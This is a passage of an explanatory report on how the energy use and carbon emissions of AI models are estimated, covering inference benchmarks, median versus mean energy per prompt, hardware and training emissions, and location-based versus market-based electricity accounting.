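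Elsworth and colleagues count the energy used by supporting models for scoring, ranking, classification and routing. They do not mention safety filters by name, but these are usually classifiers. They also do not explain how they divide the supporting models' energy among the models that write the answers. This matters for the median prompt because a filter that checks every message adds proportionally more energy to a short answer than to a long one.

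A single request to an agent can involve many model calls. A programmer might ask an agent to fix a bug. The agent calls a model to plan the work, searches the files, calls the model again to write a change, runs a test and repeats the process if the test fails. If this takes 20 model calls of 0.3 Wh each, an estimate of energy per model call would be 0.3 Wh and an estimate per user request would be 6 Wh, even though both cover the same equipment.

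Even 6 Wh could be too low. Each call may have to process the earlier conversation and the contents of several files, so later calls can use more energy than the first. Storing intermediate results reduces this repeated processing. Searching files and running tests happen largely on ordinary processors, so an estimate limited to accelerators leaves out more of an agent's work than of a chatbot's.

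Mytton argues in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per completed task is becoming more useful than energy per prompt. Energy per completed task includes failed attempts, which a per-call figure doesn't show. If an agent needs two attempts instead of one to fix a fault, its energy per call may not change, but its energy per completed task doubles. But tasks vary even more than prompts, so a published figure would need to specify the task and what counts as completing it.

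### How a narrow estimate can still be too high

Leaving out equipment makes an estimate too low, but an unrealistic test can make it too high, and the second error is often larger. The main published estimates differ in both respects:

| Estimate | Electricity counted | How the figure is produced |
|---|---|---|
| AI Energy Score | Accelerators | Measured on one request at a time |
| ML.ENERGY | Accelerators | Measured on many requests at once |
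| Jegham and colleagues | Servers and building overhead | Estimated from the speed of commercial services |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Servers and building overhead, with spare capacity added only to fleet totals | Simulated from tests on busy servers |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Servers, idle machines and building overhead | Measured in Google's own service |

AI Energy Score rates models by how much energy they use on standard tasks. All tests run on H100 GPUs to allow like-for-like comparisons, according to documentation published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Elsworth and colleagues point out that the test processes one request at a time, which is unlikely to resemble a commercial service.

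Processing requests one at a time wastes energy because a GPU has to read the language model's parameters from its memory for each new token. If it handles many users' requests together, which engineers call batching, it can use each reading for all of them. The server then draws more power in total but uses much less energy per answer.

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* (2025) tests models with different batch sizes and hardware arrangements to find the combination that uses the least energy while still responding fast enough. Elsworth and colleagues compared its figure for Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, with AI Energy Score's. ML.ENERGY's was about 0.28 Wh per prompt and AI Energy Score's about 1.7 Wh. Both the ML.ENERGY leaderboard and AI Energy Score count only GPU energy, so the choice of which equipment to count cannot explain the sixfold difference.

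Researchers cannot attach meters to closed commercial models, so they have to infer how much energy the models use. *How Hungry Is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) bases its estimates on published data about how quickly the models respond, the hardware they probably run on, and each company's PUE. It estimates that the most energy-intensive models use more than 29 Wh for a long prompt. As Llopis-Garcia notes, the method requires nothing from the AI companies, but researchers have to infer the hardware and batching. If a company batches more requests together than the researchers assume, their estimate will be too high.

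Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, tried to work out how much unrealistic tests distort the results. The study, by Microsoft employees, appeared in the journal *Joule* in 2026. Its basic calculation is:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens the server produces per second

For example, suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 7 kilowatts, produces 2,500 tokens a second for all its users and is in a building with a PUE of 1.2. An answer of 300 tokens takes 0.12 seconds of the server's capacity and uses about 0.28 Wh. If fewer requests cut the server's output to 250 tokens a second at the same power, the answer would use 2.8 Wh. In practice, a lightly loaded server draws somewhat less power, but still far more than a tenth of 7 kilowatts.

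Oviedo and colleagues ran this calculation 10,000 times with varying answer lengths, server power and PUE. They took the token speeds from Nvidia's tests of open models on fully loaded H100 servers. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per query, and half of the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

They compared their results with estimates that did not assume commercial conditions and found those estimates 4 to 20 times too high. The International Energy Agency's figure for DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, was about 2.25 Wh, compared with 0.63 Wh in their simulation. Its figure for Mixtral 8x22B, a smaller model, was 1.25 Wh, compared with 0.06 Wh. AI Energy Score's result for Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted to the same numerical precision, was 1.01 Wh, compared with 0.09 Wh.

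AI Energy Score's figure covers less equipment than the simulation's but is 11 times higher. Multiplying it by 1.7 to add the host, idle machines and cooling would make it more complete but move it even further from the energy use of a busy commercial service. An ML.ENERGY result is a better starting point for this correction because the test already uses batching. AI Energy Score tests models under equal conditions, so it is still useful for choosing the more efficient of two models, provided that both benefit similarly from batching.

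The 4-to-20 range compares other estimates with a simulation, not with metered commercial use. The simulation assumes heavily used servers and leaves spare capacity out of its figure per query. Both choices lower its results, and Microsoft has a commercial interest in low figures. But independent measurements support the general finding. Oviedo and colleagues cite two measurements of Llama 3.1 70B with batching, at 0.04 and 0.05 Wh for GPUs alone. Even tripling these to cover the other layers would leave them far below 1.01 Wh.

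The result also applies mainly to short answers. The median answer in the simulation was 300 tokens long. With a median of 5,000 tokens, which is more typical of models that reason at length before answering, the median energy rose to 3.91 Wh. A figure of 3 Wh would be far too high for a short chatbot reply but plausible for a long piece of reasoning. For agents, the simulation can add up the tokens from several calls, but it leaves out the energy used by tools and by coordinating the calls. It also assumes only 500 input tokens per query. According to the paper, reading 100,000 tokens, as a coding agent might, would take substantially more energy.

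### Why the median prompt cannot give a total

Google's 0.24 Wh is the median energy per prompt, so multiplying it by the number of prompts would give the wrong figure for the assistant's total electricity use, and probably one that is too low. Calculating the total requires the mean, which is the total energy divided by the number of prompts.

Elsworth and colleagues calculate the median in an unusual way. They do not have a separate energy figure for each prompt, so they take the average for each model, rank the models by that average and find the one that serves the middle prompt. That model's average is the published figure. Suppose an assistant handles 100 prompts with three models:

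| Model | Prompts | Average energy per prompt (Wh) | Total energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60 | 0.2 | 12 |
| Medium | 30 | 0.5 | 15 |
| Reasoning | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The median is 0.2 Wh because the small model serves the middle prompt. Multiplying the median by 100 prompts gives 20 Wh, but the assistant used 77 Wh, a mean of 0.77 Wh per prompt. The reasoning model used nearly two-thirds of the electricity, yet its energy per prompt could double without changing the published median.

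The median can also change sharply when the total hardly does. If 15 prompts move from the small model to the medium one, the middle prompt is now served by the medium model, so the median rises from 0.2 to 0.5 Wh, while total electricity use rises by only 6%. Conversely, moving just over half of a company's prompts to a smaller model could account for part of a large fall in the median, such as Google's. Google attributes most of its 33-fold reduction to improvements in its models, but has not published how its prompts were divided among them.

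Google chose the median because a few very energy-intensive prompts can distort the mean, and their effect varies over time. The median is therefore a reasonable guide to how much energy a typical question uses. For the same reason, it should not be compared directly with the 0.34 Wh that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave in June 2025 for an average ChatGPT query. Altman did not explain what equipment his figure covered or how OpenAI had calculated it.

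Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries can miss more than half of the electricity used. In a simulation by Oviedo and colleagues, one billion queries a day at the median of 0.31 Wh would use 0.31 gigawatt-hours, but the simulated total is 0.73. Part of the difference comes from a multiplier of 1.31 for uneven demand, spare servers and networking. Without it, the total is about 0.56 gigawatt-hours, so the mean query uses about 0.56 Wh, almost twice the median. If one query in ten requires long reasoning, the daily total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, more than five times the estimate based on the original median.

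Outsiders cannot make the same correction for Gemini Apps. Google calculated the 0.24 Wh from the assistant's energy consumption and number of prompts, but published neither.

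## How are hardware manufacture and model training counted?

Counting only the electricity used to answer a query leaves out manufacturing the servers and training the model. Both cause large emissions up front and then support billions of answers. An accountant has to decide how much of these emissions to include and how many answers to divide them among.

### Spreading a chip's manufacture over its working life

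Embodied emissions come from making and transporting hardware and from constructing the buildings that house it. To charge a computing job for its part of them, accountants spread the total over the hardware's service life, a step they call amortisation:

embodied emissions of a job = manufacturing emissions × hours the job uses ÷ hours the hardware works over its life

For years researchers had to guess the manufacturing emissions of AI chips, because Nvidia published no figures. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* now gives 1,312 kilograms of CO2e for a baseboard with eight H100 GPUs, or 164 kilograms per GPU. This figure covers emissions from raw material extraction to the factory gate. The consultancy WSP did the study for Nvidia with data from the suppliers of the most important parts, and outside reviewers checked it against ISO 14067. Memory accounts for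 42% of the total, and the GPU chips and all other integrated circuits together account for 25%.

If an H100 lasts four years and works around the clock, it works for 35,040 hours, and each hour carries 4.7 grams of CO2e. A longer life lowers that figure and idle time raises it:

| Service life | Works all the time (g per hour of use) | Works half the time (g per hour of use) |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 4.7 | 9.4 |
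| Six years | 3.1 | 6.2 |

Assumptions about service life vary. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, Amazon's cloud business assumes six years for server racks and 50 years for buildings, while the paper's own default for a large cloud provider's accelerators is four years. But even the highest figure in the table is small compared with the emissions from electricity. An H100 drawing 700 watts on a grid with an emission factor of 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour causes 280 grams of emissions an hour.

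Nvidia's figure for the baseboard leaves out the host processors, racks, building and eventual disposal. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accounts for the additional hardware and the building using a 2025 specification for disclosing embodied carbon from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. The specification also leaves out disposal. By this method, the host, racks, networking and building add 25% to 40% to embodied emissions.

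The paper then converts the result to 0.017 kilograms of CO2e per million tokens, assuming that an H100 processes 2.4 billion tokens a year for four years. Dividing the GPU's own 164 kilograms by those tokens gives the same figure, so the default seems to omit the extra 25% to 40%. Including it would give 0.021 to 0.024 kilograms.

Dividing manufacturing emissions by hours of use is convenient, but a newer chip does more work in an hour. Making a baseboard for Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, emits 2,274 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, 73% more than making the H100 version. But Nvidia reports that manufacturing emissions per exaflop (a billion billion calculations) fell from 0.66 to 0.50 grams. That comparison assumes each chip performs as many calculations as it could over its life, and real workloads perform fewer.

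*The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* (2026) reports that Google's life-cycle study of its own accelerators, tensor processing units (TPUs), found between 386 and 1,101 grams per exaflop over a six-year life. These figures are hundreds of times higher than Nvidia's, mainly because they cover the whole life cycle, including electricity.

### Why the buyer's inventory looks different

Suppose a cloud company buys 10,000 H100s. Under the GHG Protocol's rule for capital goods, it reports all 1,640 tonnes of their manufacturing emissions in the year of purchase, but it would normally allocate 410 tonnes a year to its customers for four years. Llopis-Garcia argues that the two practices are compatible. The rule governs how a company reports its own capital goods, and a supplier can still divide those emissions among the units of service it sells.

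The totals match only if the chips last as long as the company assumed. If it scraps them after three years, its customers will have counted 1,230 tonnes, and no one's figure for computing will include the remaining 410. If it runs them for six years and keeps assigning the same emissions to each hour of use, customers will have counted 2,460 tonnes. The timing also differs, so a company that is building quickly can report a steep rise in Scope 3 while the embodied emissions of each answer fall.

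Reused hardware raises a similar problem. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), which describes running a 70-billion-parameter model on second-hand GPUs, calculates embodied emissions in two ways. One spreads the whole manufacturing footprint over the GPUs' second life. The other assigns the whole footprint to the first data centre and none to the new owner. The paper treats the results as upper and lower bounds and says the choice between them depends on the accounting framework.

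### Which computing counts as training

A model's training emissions can be spread in the same way as a chip's manufacturing emissions. The first decision is what to include. Kim and colleagues point out that a training figure may cover only a single run, or also failed runs, data preparation and the search for good settings.

Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) published the first broad study of a large language model's carbon footprint, *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*. BLOOM is an open model trained in France in 2022. They started with the final training run, which used 384 GPUs for 118 days, or 1.08 million GPU-hours. They multiplied the GPU-hours by the chip's rated power of 400 watts to get 433 megawatt-hours, then applied the French grid's emission factor to get 24.7 tonnes of CO2e. Bahi and colleagues cite both figures.

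They then measured the computer cluster with its servers idle and with its servers training. Idle servers drew 64 kilowatts, and training added another 109. Finally they estimated the emissions from making the servers, assuming a six-year life and 85% use, and added up the rest of the project's computing. The total grew at each step:

| What the total includes | Tonnes of CO2e |
|---|---|
| Electricity for the final run's computing | 24.7 |
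| Plus the servers' idle power | 39.3 |
| Plus hardware manufacture | 50.5 |
| Plus the project's other models and tests | 123.8 |

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* attributes the rough doubling of BLOOM's training figure to embodied emissions, but idle power added more (14.6 tonnes, against 11.2 for hardware). The total including both is probably still a little low, because the calculation appears to leave out another 27 kilowatts drawn by the cluster's cooling and networking. In proportion, that would add about 6 tonnes.

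BLOOM's final training run accounted for only 37% of the electricity that the project's computing used. Most of the rest went into training smaller models, including one with 104 billion parameters, that helped the team choose BLOOM's design. The team released several of these models, so the emissions from training them should arguably be attributed to them rather than to BLOOM.

*Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research organisation. The models have between 20 million and 13 billion active parameters (those used for any one token). The researchers logged GPU power on one server several times a second during each run, scaled the result to all the servers and multiplied it by the data centre's PUE. Power was above 85%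 of the GPU's maximum during training but fell to about 15% whenever the system saved a copy of the model. Multiplying hours by rated power, as the BLOOM study did, misses these drops.

The total was 493 tonnes, of which 312 came from the final training runs, 159 from development and 22 from hardware manufacture. Development consisted of 813 runs to test settings, data mixtures and training methods, and emitted about half as much as the final runs. These figures are lower bounds because the meters covered only GPUs.

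The hardware figure is the weakest of the three. No footprint from Nvidia was available, so Morrison and colleagues used the BLOOM study's estimate of 3,700 kilograms for a server with eight GPUs. The GPUs make up 1,200 kilograms of this, or 150 each, which is close to Nvidia's later figure. The other 2,500 kilograms come from the manufacturer's data sheet for a different server, chosen as the nearest match. On that estimate, the whole server has about three times the footprint of its GPUs, whereas the Open Compute Project's method adds at most 40% to the GPUs' footprint for the rest of the server. If the lower figure is right, the 22 tonnes should be about 11.

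Commercial developers seem to devote a much larger share of their computing to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for Epoch AI, a research group:

| Company | Spending on research and development computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
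| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their total spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of final training runs from the computation used for each released model and the price of renting GPUs, so the shares of total spending that went to final runs are rough. One model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated spending on final runs, and its cost could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

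If emissions were proportional to spending, all development would emit 4 to 10 times as much as the final training runs. The true multiple may be lower, because GPUs are often idle between experiments and draw less power then. Some of the spending went on models that the companies had not yet released or never would, and it is not obvious which released model, if any, should count those emissions.

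### How many tokens a model will serve

The second decision is what to divide by. For a per-token figure, the natural choice is the number of tokens the model will process before its developer retires it, but no developer of the most advanced models publishes this number.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assumes that training such a model emits 10,000 tonnes, based on Meta's disclosure for one of its Llama models. *The ultimate carbon cost of a ChatGPT query* cites two outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, of 9,700 and 12,456 tonnes. For the lifetime total, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* takes 100 trillion tokens as its central guess and tests values ten times lower and higher. It applies them to a hypothetical company that buys 17.6 billion tokens a year:

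| Tokens over the model's life | Training emissions per million tokens (kg) | Training's share of the company's AI footprint |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1 | 83% |
| 100 trillion | 0.1 | 32% |
| 1,000 trillion | 0.01 | 5% |

The company's AI use and training emissions are the same in every row. Counting all development could also multiply the 10,000 tonnes by ten, judging by OpenAI's spending. The figure per million tokens could then vary a thousandfold, from 0.01 to 10 kilograms.

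A developer could narrow this range by publishing its token count, but it would still have to guess how long the model will stay in use. If a newer model replaces it earlier than expected, the training emissions are spread over fewer tokens, and customers who have already filed their reports will have counted too little. The developer of an open model cannot know the total number of tokens, because anyone can download and run the model. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers only training and validation for this reason.

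Another approach is to estimate how many prompts a model must answer before serving it has emitted as much as training it. Morrison and colleagues did this for their OLMo 2 7B model by running 2,400 real chat prompts on a single H100 GPU. The estimate was about 21 billion prompts when the GPU received all the test prompts at once, but only about 1 billion when they arrived at one per second, because each answer then used far more energy. Inefficient serving can therefore make training look like a small part of total emissions.

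Comparing each year's development with the same year's inference avoids the need for a forecast. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. If a dollar of computing caused the same emissions in both uses, development would add about 1.5 times the emissions of inference. This method attributes the emissions from developing future models to current users, and the ratio would change every year for a fast-growing company.

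Mistral AI, a French developer, has published the best-known life-cycle assessment of a commercial language model. The consultancy Carbone 4 carried it out with support from ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) puts the Large 2 model's total emissions at 20,400 tonnes of CO2e as of January 2025, and those of a 400-token reply from the company's assistant, Le Chat, at 1.14 grams. Both figures include hardware manufacture and use location-based emission factors for electricity.

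The total of 20,400 tonnes is hard to interpret because Mistral AI presents it as the footprint of training the model, but also describes it as the impact after 18 months of use. ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has* reports that it covers training and use together. If so, outsiders cannot tell how much came from training. At 1.14 grams each, about 18 billion replies would emit 20,400 tonnes, so use could account for much of the total or very little of it, depending on how many replies the model has generated.

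The ratio of inference emissions to life-cycle emissions would show how much of a model's footprint comes from inference, but Mistral AI proposes that companies track this ratio internally and disclose it only if they wish. It thinks disclosure could become mandatory for the absolute emissions from training and the emissions of one additional use.

### One figure or two

Some of these proposals keep training apart from the figure per token. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends a separate line because the training estimate is so uncertain that it could hide changes in everything else. If a customer moved its work to a cleaner grid, for instance, a revision to the developer's token forecast could mask the improvement. Customers can also do little about a finished training run, whereas they can choose a more efficient model or a cleaner region for future use. The paper still expects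 customers to include the training line in their inventories, and it includes that line in the total for its hypothetical company.

The argument for a single figure is based on the GHG Protocol's rule for purchased services, which requires a company to count all emissions up to the point where it receives the service. Llopis-Garcia's token-based method for buyers therefore includes a share of emissions from the final training runs in the main emission factor. He reports emissions from all development on a separate line that buyers never add to the factor, because he estimates them from industry-wide spending rather than data on the specific model. If the factor included all development instead of only the final runs, it would be 1.5 to 2.9 times as large.

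A single figure for training and serving emissions also shows a trade-off that separate lines can hide. Morrison and colleagues describe how developers now train small models on far more data than would be most efficient for reaching a given ability. This raises training emissions but reduces the compute needed for each answer. A buyer that looks only at serving emissions would see the reduction but miss the extra emissions from training.

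For now, the uncertainty is a reason to report these emissions on separate lines. Llopis-Garcia's all-inclusive factor for a mid-sized model is 0.039 kilograms per million tokens at the world-average grid, less than half of the 0.1 kilograms that *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* assigns to training alone. The two methods describe different models, but a buyer who saw only the totals could not tell how much of the gap came from assumptions about training. If developers published their training emissions and token counts, the argument for a single figure would be much stronger.

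### Models trained on other models' outputs

Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher", a technique called distillation. The student needs less computing than it otherwise would, partly because training the teacher already used a great deal. Should the student's footprint include some of the teacher's training emissions?

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* proposes treating the teacher model's answers like recycled metal. A manufacturer that uses recycled aluminium counts the energy used to reprocess it but not the emissions from the original smelting. The student model's developer would likewise count the electricity used to generate the teacher's answers, while the teacher's training emissions would remain attributed to the teacher. The paper describes the resulting incentive to use distillation as a benefit, since distillation saves computing.

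This rule adds very little to the footprint of a distilled model. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation. Even at 10 watt-hours each, a high estimate, generating them would have used about 130 megawatt-hours. On a grid that emits 0.4 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, that is 52 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the emissions from training a leading model.

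The recycling rule also conflicts with including training emissions in the emission factor for each token. If the factor includes a share of the teacher's training emissions, a developer that buys tokens to train a student takes on some of those emissions. At 0.1 kilograms per million tokens, buying a trillion tokens would add 100 tonnes of training emissions to the developer's footprint, while under the recycling rule it would add none. The rule works least well for a teacher that its developer never releases. Such a model serves no customers, so its training emissions will not appear in any product's footprint unless they are assigned to its students.

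### Why hardware is a few per cent of some footprints and half of others

Published estimates of hardware's share of the footprint vary widely. Manufacturing accounts for 4% to 5% of the OLMo total, 22% of BLOOM's and roughly 30% of Google's figure for a Gemini prompt. Llopis-Garcia puts the share at 2.8% for a mid-sized model on the world-average grid, plus 1.3% for constructing the data centre. Carbone 4's *A New Milestone for Environmental Transparency in Generative AI* describes hardware as a significant part of Mistral's footprint, though electricity is the main source.

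Most of this variation comes from the emission factor for electricity. Training BLOOM used about 690 megawatt-hours, including idle power, and its share of hardware manufacture was 11.2 tonnes. Changing only the emission factor gives:

| Emission factor (g per kWh) | Electricity (tonnes) | Hardware (tonnes) | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 241 | 11.2 | 4% |
| 57 | 39 | 11.2 | 22% |
| 16 | 11 | 11.2 | 50% |
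| 0 | 0 | 11.2 | 100% |

The carbon intensity in the first row is close to that of the grids in Texas and Iowa where the Allen Institute trained its models, and 57 grams is the figure for the French grid that BLOOM used. The zero corresponds to one early OLMo model. Morrison and colleagues assign it no electricity emissions because the supercomputer that trained it runs entirely on hydroelectric power, so hardware would make up its whole footprint.

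Under the market-based method, a company can also report a low emission factor, and so electricity emissions close to zero, while its servers draw from the same grid as before. Hardware's share of the reported footprint then rises towards 100%, even though manufacturing emissions have not increased.

Bahi and colleagues find that published assessments of AI rarely quantify hardware manufacture. With electricity from an average grid, this omission lowers the total footprint by only a few per cent. The omitted share is largest for companies that report the cleanest electricity, because manufacturing may account for most of their remaining emissions.

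## How do location-based and market-based figures differ?

A company's reported emissions from electricity depend on which of the GHG Protocol's two Scope 2 methods it uses. Both methods multiply the same metered electricity use by different emission factors.

### Two emission factors for the same electricity

The location-based method uses the average emission factor of the grid where the company consumes the power:

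location-based emissions = electricity used × average emission factor of the local grid

A company with sites on several grids does this for each grid and adds up the results. As Deloitte's *5.6 Process for Calculating GHG Emissions* explains, the factor is an average for electricity generation in a defined area, so the company's choice of supplier doesn't affect it. The total falls if the company uses less electricity or moves work to a cleaner grid, or if the grid itself becomes cleaner.

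The market-based method takes its factors from the company's own purchases:

market-based emissions = sum over all purchases (electricity purchased × emission factor of that purchase) + remaining electricity × residual mix

The market-based method follows contracts instead of the physical current, because nobody can trace power from a particular wind farm to a particular server once it enters a grid. A purchase of wind or solar power has an emission factor of zero. The residual mix is the emission factor for grid electricity that nobody has claimed.

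Most large companies have to report both totals under the GHG Protocol's 2015 Scope 2 Guidance. According to EDF Energy's *Carbon reporting*, this applies to any company operating in a country where contractual information about electricity exists, including the United States, Australia, Japan and countries in Europe. The Guidance doesn't make either total the official one. A company chooses which to use for its climate targets and must state its choice.

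Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all use market-based figures in their headline totals. The schedule attached to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on Amazon gives the location-based total only in a footnote.

### Certificates, purchase agreements and the residual mix

An energy attribute certificate records that a power plant generated one megawatt-hour from a given source. Americans call it a renewable energy certificate, and Europeans call it a guarantee of origin. A registry issues the certificate to the plant's owner, who can sell it with the electricity or separately ("unbundled"). The final buyer cancels it in the registry so nobody else can claim the same megawatt-hour. The buyer can then count one megawatt-hour of its own consumption at that plant's emission factor.

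A power purchase agreement is a long-term contract for the output of a particular plant, often signed before construction. Many are purely financial. The plant sells its electricity on the wholesale market, and the company pays or receives the difference between the market price and an agreed price. The company's data centre continues to run on ordinary grid power. Where certificates exist, the company has to keep those that come with the agreement in order to claim the clean power, because selling them transfers that right to the buyer.

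Purchases must also meet the Guidance's quality criteria, which require certificates to come from the same market as the consumption and from a period close to the reporting year. A market can span separate grids, so a data centre in Virginia can use certificates from a wind farm in Texas. The criteria do not require the plant to generate in the same hour as the data centre uses the power, but the GHG Protocol has proposed adding this requirement. In 2025, Google began using certificates that record the hour of generation, according to Trellis' *Google's AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*.

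For each megawatt-hour, a company uses the first of these factors that is available:

1. the factor on a certificate
2. the factor in a contract, such as a power purchase agreement in a country without certificates
3. the electricity supplier's own factor for the power it delivers
4. the residual mix
5. the grid average

*Accounting of Scope 2 Emissions*, a technical note from the disclosure platform CDP, follows the same order but puts certificates and contracts under one heading.

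The fourth factor, the residual mix, prevents double counting. Suppose a grid generates 900 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and emits 360,000 tonnes of CO2e, an average of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. Some customers claim 100 GWh of its wind power. The other 800 GWh then account for all 360,000 tonnes, so the residual mix is 450 grams per kilowatt-hour. If the remaining customers used the grid average instead, they would take credit for wind power that others had already claimed.

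Complete residual mixes exist only for Europe, where the Association of Issuing Bodies publishes them. Alphabet, Google's parent company, acknowledges in the appendix to Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* that the lack of residual mixes elsewhere may lead to double counting. For the United States, Amazon uses a residual mix from the certification programme Green-e. This mix is partial because it removes only the sales that Green-e has certified. Microsoft uses residual mixes in Europe and grid averages everywhere else. The three companies therefore calculate their market-based totals slightly differently.

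According to *An overview of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol Scope 2 Guidance Consultation* (2025), a summary by the law firm Philip Lee, the GHG Protocol's proposed revision would end the use of grid averages in the market-based method. The revision would also remove from the residual mix any generation that utilities have already allocated to customers as part of their standard service.

### The two methods on one electricity bill

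Suppose a company uses 100 GWh a year on the imaginary grid above. A power purchase agreement covers 60 GWh and certificates cover another 30 GWh, all from wind farms on the same grid. The company has bought nothing to cover the last 10 GWh.

| Electricity | GWh | Location-based factor (g/kWh) | Location-based emissions (tonnes) | Market-based factor (g/kWh) | Market-based emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
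| Purchase agreement | 60 | 400 | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Certificates | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 |
| No purchase | 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 450 | 4,500 |
| Total | 100 | | 40,000 | | 4,500 |

The market-based total is about a ninth of the location-based one. But the market-based figure is higher for the last 10 GWh, because the residual mix excludes the wind power that customers have claimed. A neighbouring company with the same consumption and no clean-power purchases would report 40,000 tonnes by the location-based method and 45,000 by the market-based one.

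Across the whole grid, the two methods give the same total. Other customers claim the remaining 10 GWh of wind power and use 790 GWh of unclaimed electricity, so their market-based emissions are 355,500 tonnes. Adding the company's 4,500 tonnes gives 360,000 tonnes, the amount the grid emitted. The 35,500 tonnes removed from the company's total are counted in other customers' totals instead.

This works only if everyone uses the residual mix. If all customers applied the grid average to their unclaimed electricity, their market-based totals would add up to 320,000 tonnes, and the other 40,000 tonnes would be missing from everyone's market-based Scope 2 figures. The neighbour in the example also couldn't tell from its own report that another company had claimed the wind power.

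The company's market-based total also depends on which purchases it makes. If it stopped buying certificates but kept its purchase agreement, it would apply the residual mix to 40 GWh instead of 10. At 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, its total would rise from 4,500 to 18,000 tonnes, with no change in its electricity use or its location-based total. Neither total shows whether certificates or purchase agreements reduce the power system's emissions.

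### Why carbon offsets stay out of Scope 2

The accounting rules treat certificates and carbon offsets differently, although companies often mention them together. An offset, or carbon credit, represents one tonne of CO2e that a project has avoided or removed, for example by planting trees. It has no connection with the buyer's electricity, so it can't change the emission factor and does not enter Scope 2 under either method. If a company reports offsets, it must do so separately from its inventory.

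If the company in the example bought 1,000 offsets, its market-based total would still be 4,500 tonnes, although it could publish a separate "net" figure of 3,500. If it bought 1,000 more certificates instead, they would cover another 1 GWh and cut the total by 450 tonnes. On a grid with a residual mix of 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, the same certificates would cut the total by only 50 tonnes, because a certificate represents an amount of electricity rather than a fixed number of tonnes.

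Meta's *Environmental Data Index* (2025) separates the effect of contracts and certificates from that of carbon credits. After Meta applies its contracts and certificates, its 2024 emissions total 8,200,595 tonnes across all three scopes. It then subtracts 50,000 tonnes of carbon credits to reach a "net total" of 8,150,595 tonnes.

Until February 2025, Microsoft bought short-term certificates and carbon removal credits from existing projects to support its annual claim to be carbon neutral, according to its *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026). Only the change in certificate purchases could affect its Scope 2 total.

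### Zero-emission training at Meta

Meta gives both figures for individual AI models in its model cards, the documents released with its models. *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a page in Microsoft's model catalogue, reproduces the figures for the three Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in 2024. The number before the "B" in each model's name is its parameter count in billions.

| Model | Training time (million GPU-hours) | Location-based emissions (tonnes) | Market-based emissions (tonnes) |
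|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 420 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 | 2,040 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 | 8,930 | 0 |
| Total | 39.3 | 11,390 | 0 |

The often-quoted 11,390 tonnes is the total for all three models. The catalogue page for the 70B model also includes this total, so readers can easily mistake it for the emissions from that model's 7.0 million GPU-hours. At the card's figure of 0.7 kilowatts per GPU, those hours use 4.9 GWh, so 11,390 tonnes would imply 2.3 kilograms of CO2e per kilowatt-hour, more than twice what a coal-fired power station typically emits.

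With the correct 39.3 million hours, the electricity comes to 27.5 GWh and the emission factor to 0.41 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for a US grid. For example, Meta's 2024 totals for its data centre in Altoona, Iowa, imply a factor of 0.42.

Meta's calculation is still not entirely clear. According to the card, the power figure is adjusted for the data centre's overhead, but 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum. A user on Hugging Face asked Meta to explain its method (mrchrisadams, in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint*). If Meta multiplied the 700 watts by its average PUE of 1.08 before calculating emissions, the implied emission factor would be 0.38 instead of 0.41.

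The market-based figures are zero because of Meta's company-wide energy purchases. According to the card text on Nvidia's *Llama 3.1 70B* page, Meta has matched all of its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020. The card also says Meta has maintained net zero emissions in its operations, but only the matching is relevant to Scope 2, since a net zero claim can also rely on offsets. Meta gave the same reason for Llama 4. ConductAtlas' *Greenhouse Gas Emissions and Energy Disclosure*, which records the text of the Llama 4 card, lists 7.38 million GPU-hours, with emissions of 1,999 tonnes by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method.

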